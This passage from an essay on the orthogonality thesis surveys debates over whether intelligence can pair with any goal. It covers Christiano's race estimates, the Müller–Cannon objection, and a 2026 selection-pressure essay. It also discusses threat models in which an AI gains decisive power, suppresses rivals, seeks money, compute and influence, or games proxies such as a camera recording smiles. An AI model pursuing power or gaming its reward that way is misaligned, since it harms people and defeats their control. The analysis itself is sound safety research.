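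Some goals might still take more resources to pursue than others. Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, suggested that a system may have to use some of its resources to apply skills that serve its own sensory rewards to anything else. He also thought that the page's voters were far too confident in the strong form of the thesis. The only robust argument he saw for it concerned agents with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't establish anything about efficiency.

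Christiano estimated how much a small inefficiency would matter in a race between two projects. If productivity typically varies at random by a factor of two either way, a project with a 5 percent handicap still wins 48 percent of the time. If the outcome depended on the average of 100 independent rounds, luck would matter less, and the same project would win only about 30 percent of the time.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps one meaning

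Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the standard argument for AI risk uses the thesis. That argument combines the claim that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first claim requires *general* intelligence, while the second requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. If so, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

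Müller and Cannon have argued online that an AI would have to be able to widen the frame of a problem to escape control, whereas orthogonality holds only for an intelligence that does not reflect on its goals. But an agent can widen the frame in order to serve its goal. The fruit robot might realise that it needs a sugar sensor and work out how to get one, without asking whether sweet fruit is worth picking. Arbital's reply to similar objections is that if an AI can build vast structures in space, it doesn't matter whether anyone's definition counts it as intelligent. The standard argument is valid if instrumental intelligence alone is enough to escape human control, and Müller and Cannon would need to show that it isn't.

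Their distinction is more useful when the agent's concepts change. A diamond maximizer that discovers isotopes has to decide which carbon atoms count, which means reflecting on its goal whether or not it was built to. It could still decide by an arbitrary rule, so its decision need not be humane.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft proposed a stronger link, that getting beyond some level of intelligence may require a "philosophical ability" that also leads every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough either to rule this out or to call it likely. Bennett's *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* argues against the strong form on the grounds that intelligence depends on embodiment. Changing the idealised computer that interprets AIXI's programs can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly, so nobody can rate an agent's intelligence apart from the machine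 it runs on. This is compatible with the weak form, which needs only one suitable combination of agent and machine for each goal.

### Whether competition removes trivial goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by a writer called lumpenspace, accepts that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it argues that we shouldn't expect an AI that keeps improving itself to stay devoted to a trivial goal picked up in training. To keep pursuing paperclips, the AI would have to reinterpret "paperclip" under each new theory of physics, refuse changes that would make it more competitive, and hold off rivals without these constraints. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace predicts that competition favours agents that value greater intelligence for its own sake.

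Critics replied that this doesn't contradict the thesis, which was never about what competition favours. Several added that the difficulty of preserving a goal through changes of ontology was already a main reason they expected alignment to be hard. Lumpenspace was surprised that people who stress this difficulty for good goals ignore it for bad ones. The point is fair, but if an AI drifts from a goal that people chose carefully, they lose what they wanted, whereas an AI that drifts from paperclips to something else may be no better for them.

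Another critic doubted that "more intelligence" is a single destination, since there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to learn. A commenter pointed out that ants thrive without much intelligence because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

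The essay calls lock-in the crux. An AI with a trivial goal might gain decisive power early and suppress its rivals, so it would not need to remain the most efficient competitor. Lumpenspace replies that it would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats, all of which reward intelligence. That is plausible, but using intelligence to protect a goal doesn't require giving it up. Christiano's estimate also suggests that a small translation overhead might not decide a short race. The essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary inherited goals. The experiments on trained goals can't settle this, because none involved systems that redesigned themselves over many generations.

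### Which arguments about risk need arbitrary goals

Arguments that AI could be dangerous make different assumptions about goals, so limits on what systems can represent and pursue affect some arguments much more than others.

| Argument | What it assumes about goals | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| A very intelligent AI might not be kind | At least one unkind goal is possible | The weak form is enough |
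| A goal drawn at random from all possible goals would almost certainly be bad for people | Training resembles a random draw | Fails, because training favours some goals over others |
| An AI will become vastly more capable and keep a trivial goal | The goal survives changes in the AI's concepts | Uncertain |
| Training gets the goal slightly wrong, and powerful optimization makes the error serious | Some likely errors lead to harm | Doesn't need arbitrary goals |
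| An AI will seek power because power helps with most goals | The goal is ambitious enough for power to help, and conflicts with people's interests | Doesn't need arbitrary goals |

A commenter on a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive* defended the argument that slight errors in an AI's goals would be fatal. If the goals compatible with human life form a thin thread through a space with a huge number of dimensions, nearly any small error leads off the thread. Errors don't have to be possible in every direction, as long as they don't all run along the thread. Another commenter objected that misalignment need not mean death, since an AI that wanted only to shut itself down would be misaligned but harmless. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the likely errors are harmful, which counting all possible goals doesn't provide.

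Simple goals can lead to harmful errors. Keeping a smile on the grandmother's face, getting stones past the diamond tester and getting doctors to approve letters can all be stated briefly in terms of features a system could easily have. Limiting goals to simple functions of learned features would therefore not rule out such errors.

A missing concept offers some protection, because a system steers poorly towards a goal it can't represent. But the system may need quite different concepts to acquire the means to its goal, such as money, computing power and influence over people, which Armstrong expects agents to find useful whatever their final goals. Language models already have these concepts from their training text. A system with only a vague idea of its goal could therefore be very skilled at gaining power to pursue it. A Go program has no concept of money or of the people who could switch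 it off, so it would be harmless even if it had a very strange goal.

A limit on which goals an AI can have could also make the danger worse. Christiano thought that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, because they seemed to him more likely to rule out AIs that pursue human values than AIs that pursue paperclips. According to Arbital, he gives some weight to the possibility that powerful AIs could stably hold only some goals, perhaps because trainers can adequately supervise only goals about sensory data. In that case, people could build a care robot that reliably tries to make its camera record smiles, but not one that reliably cares whether the grandmother it looks after is contented.
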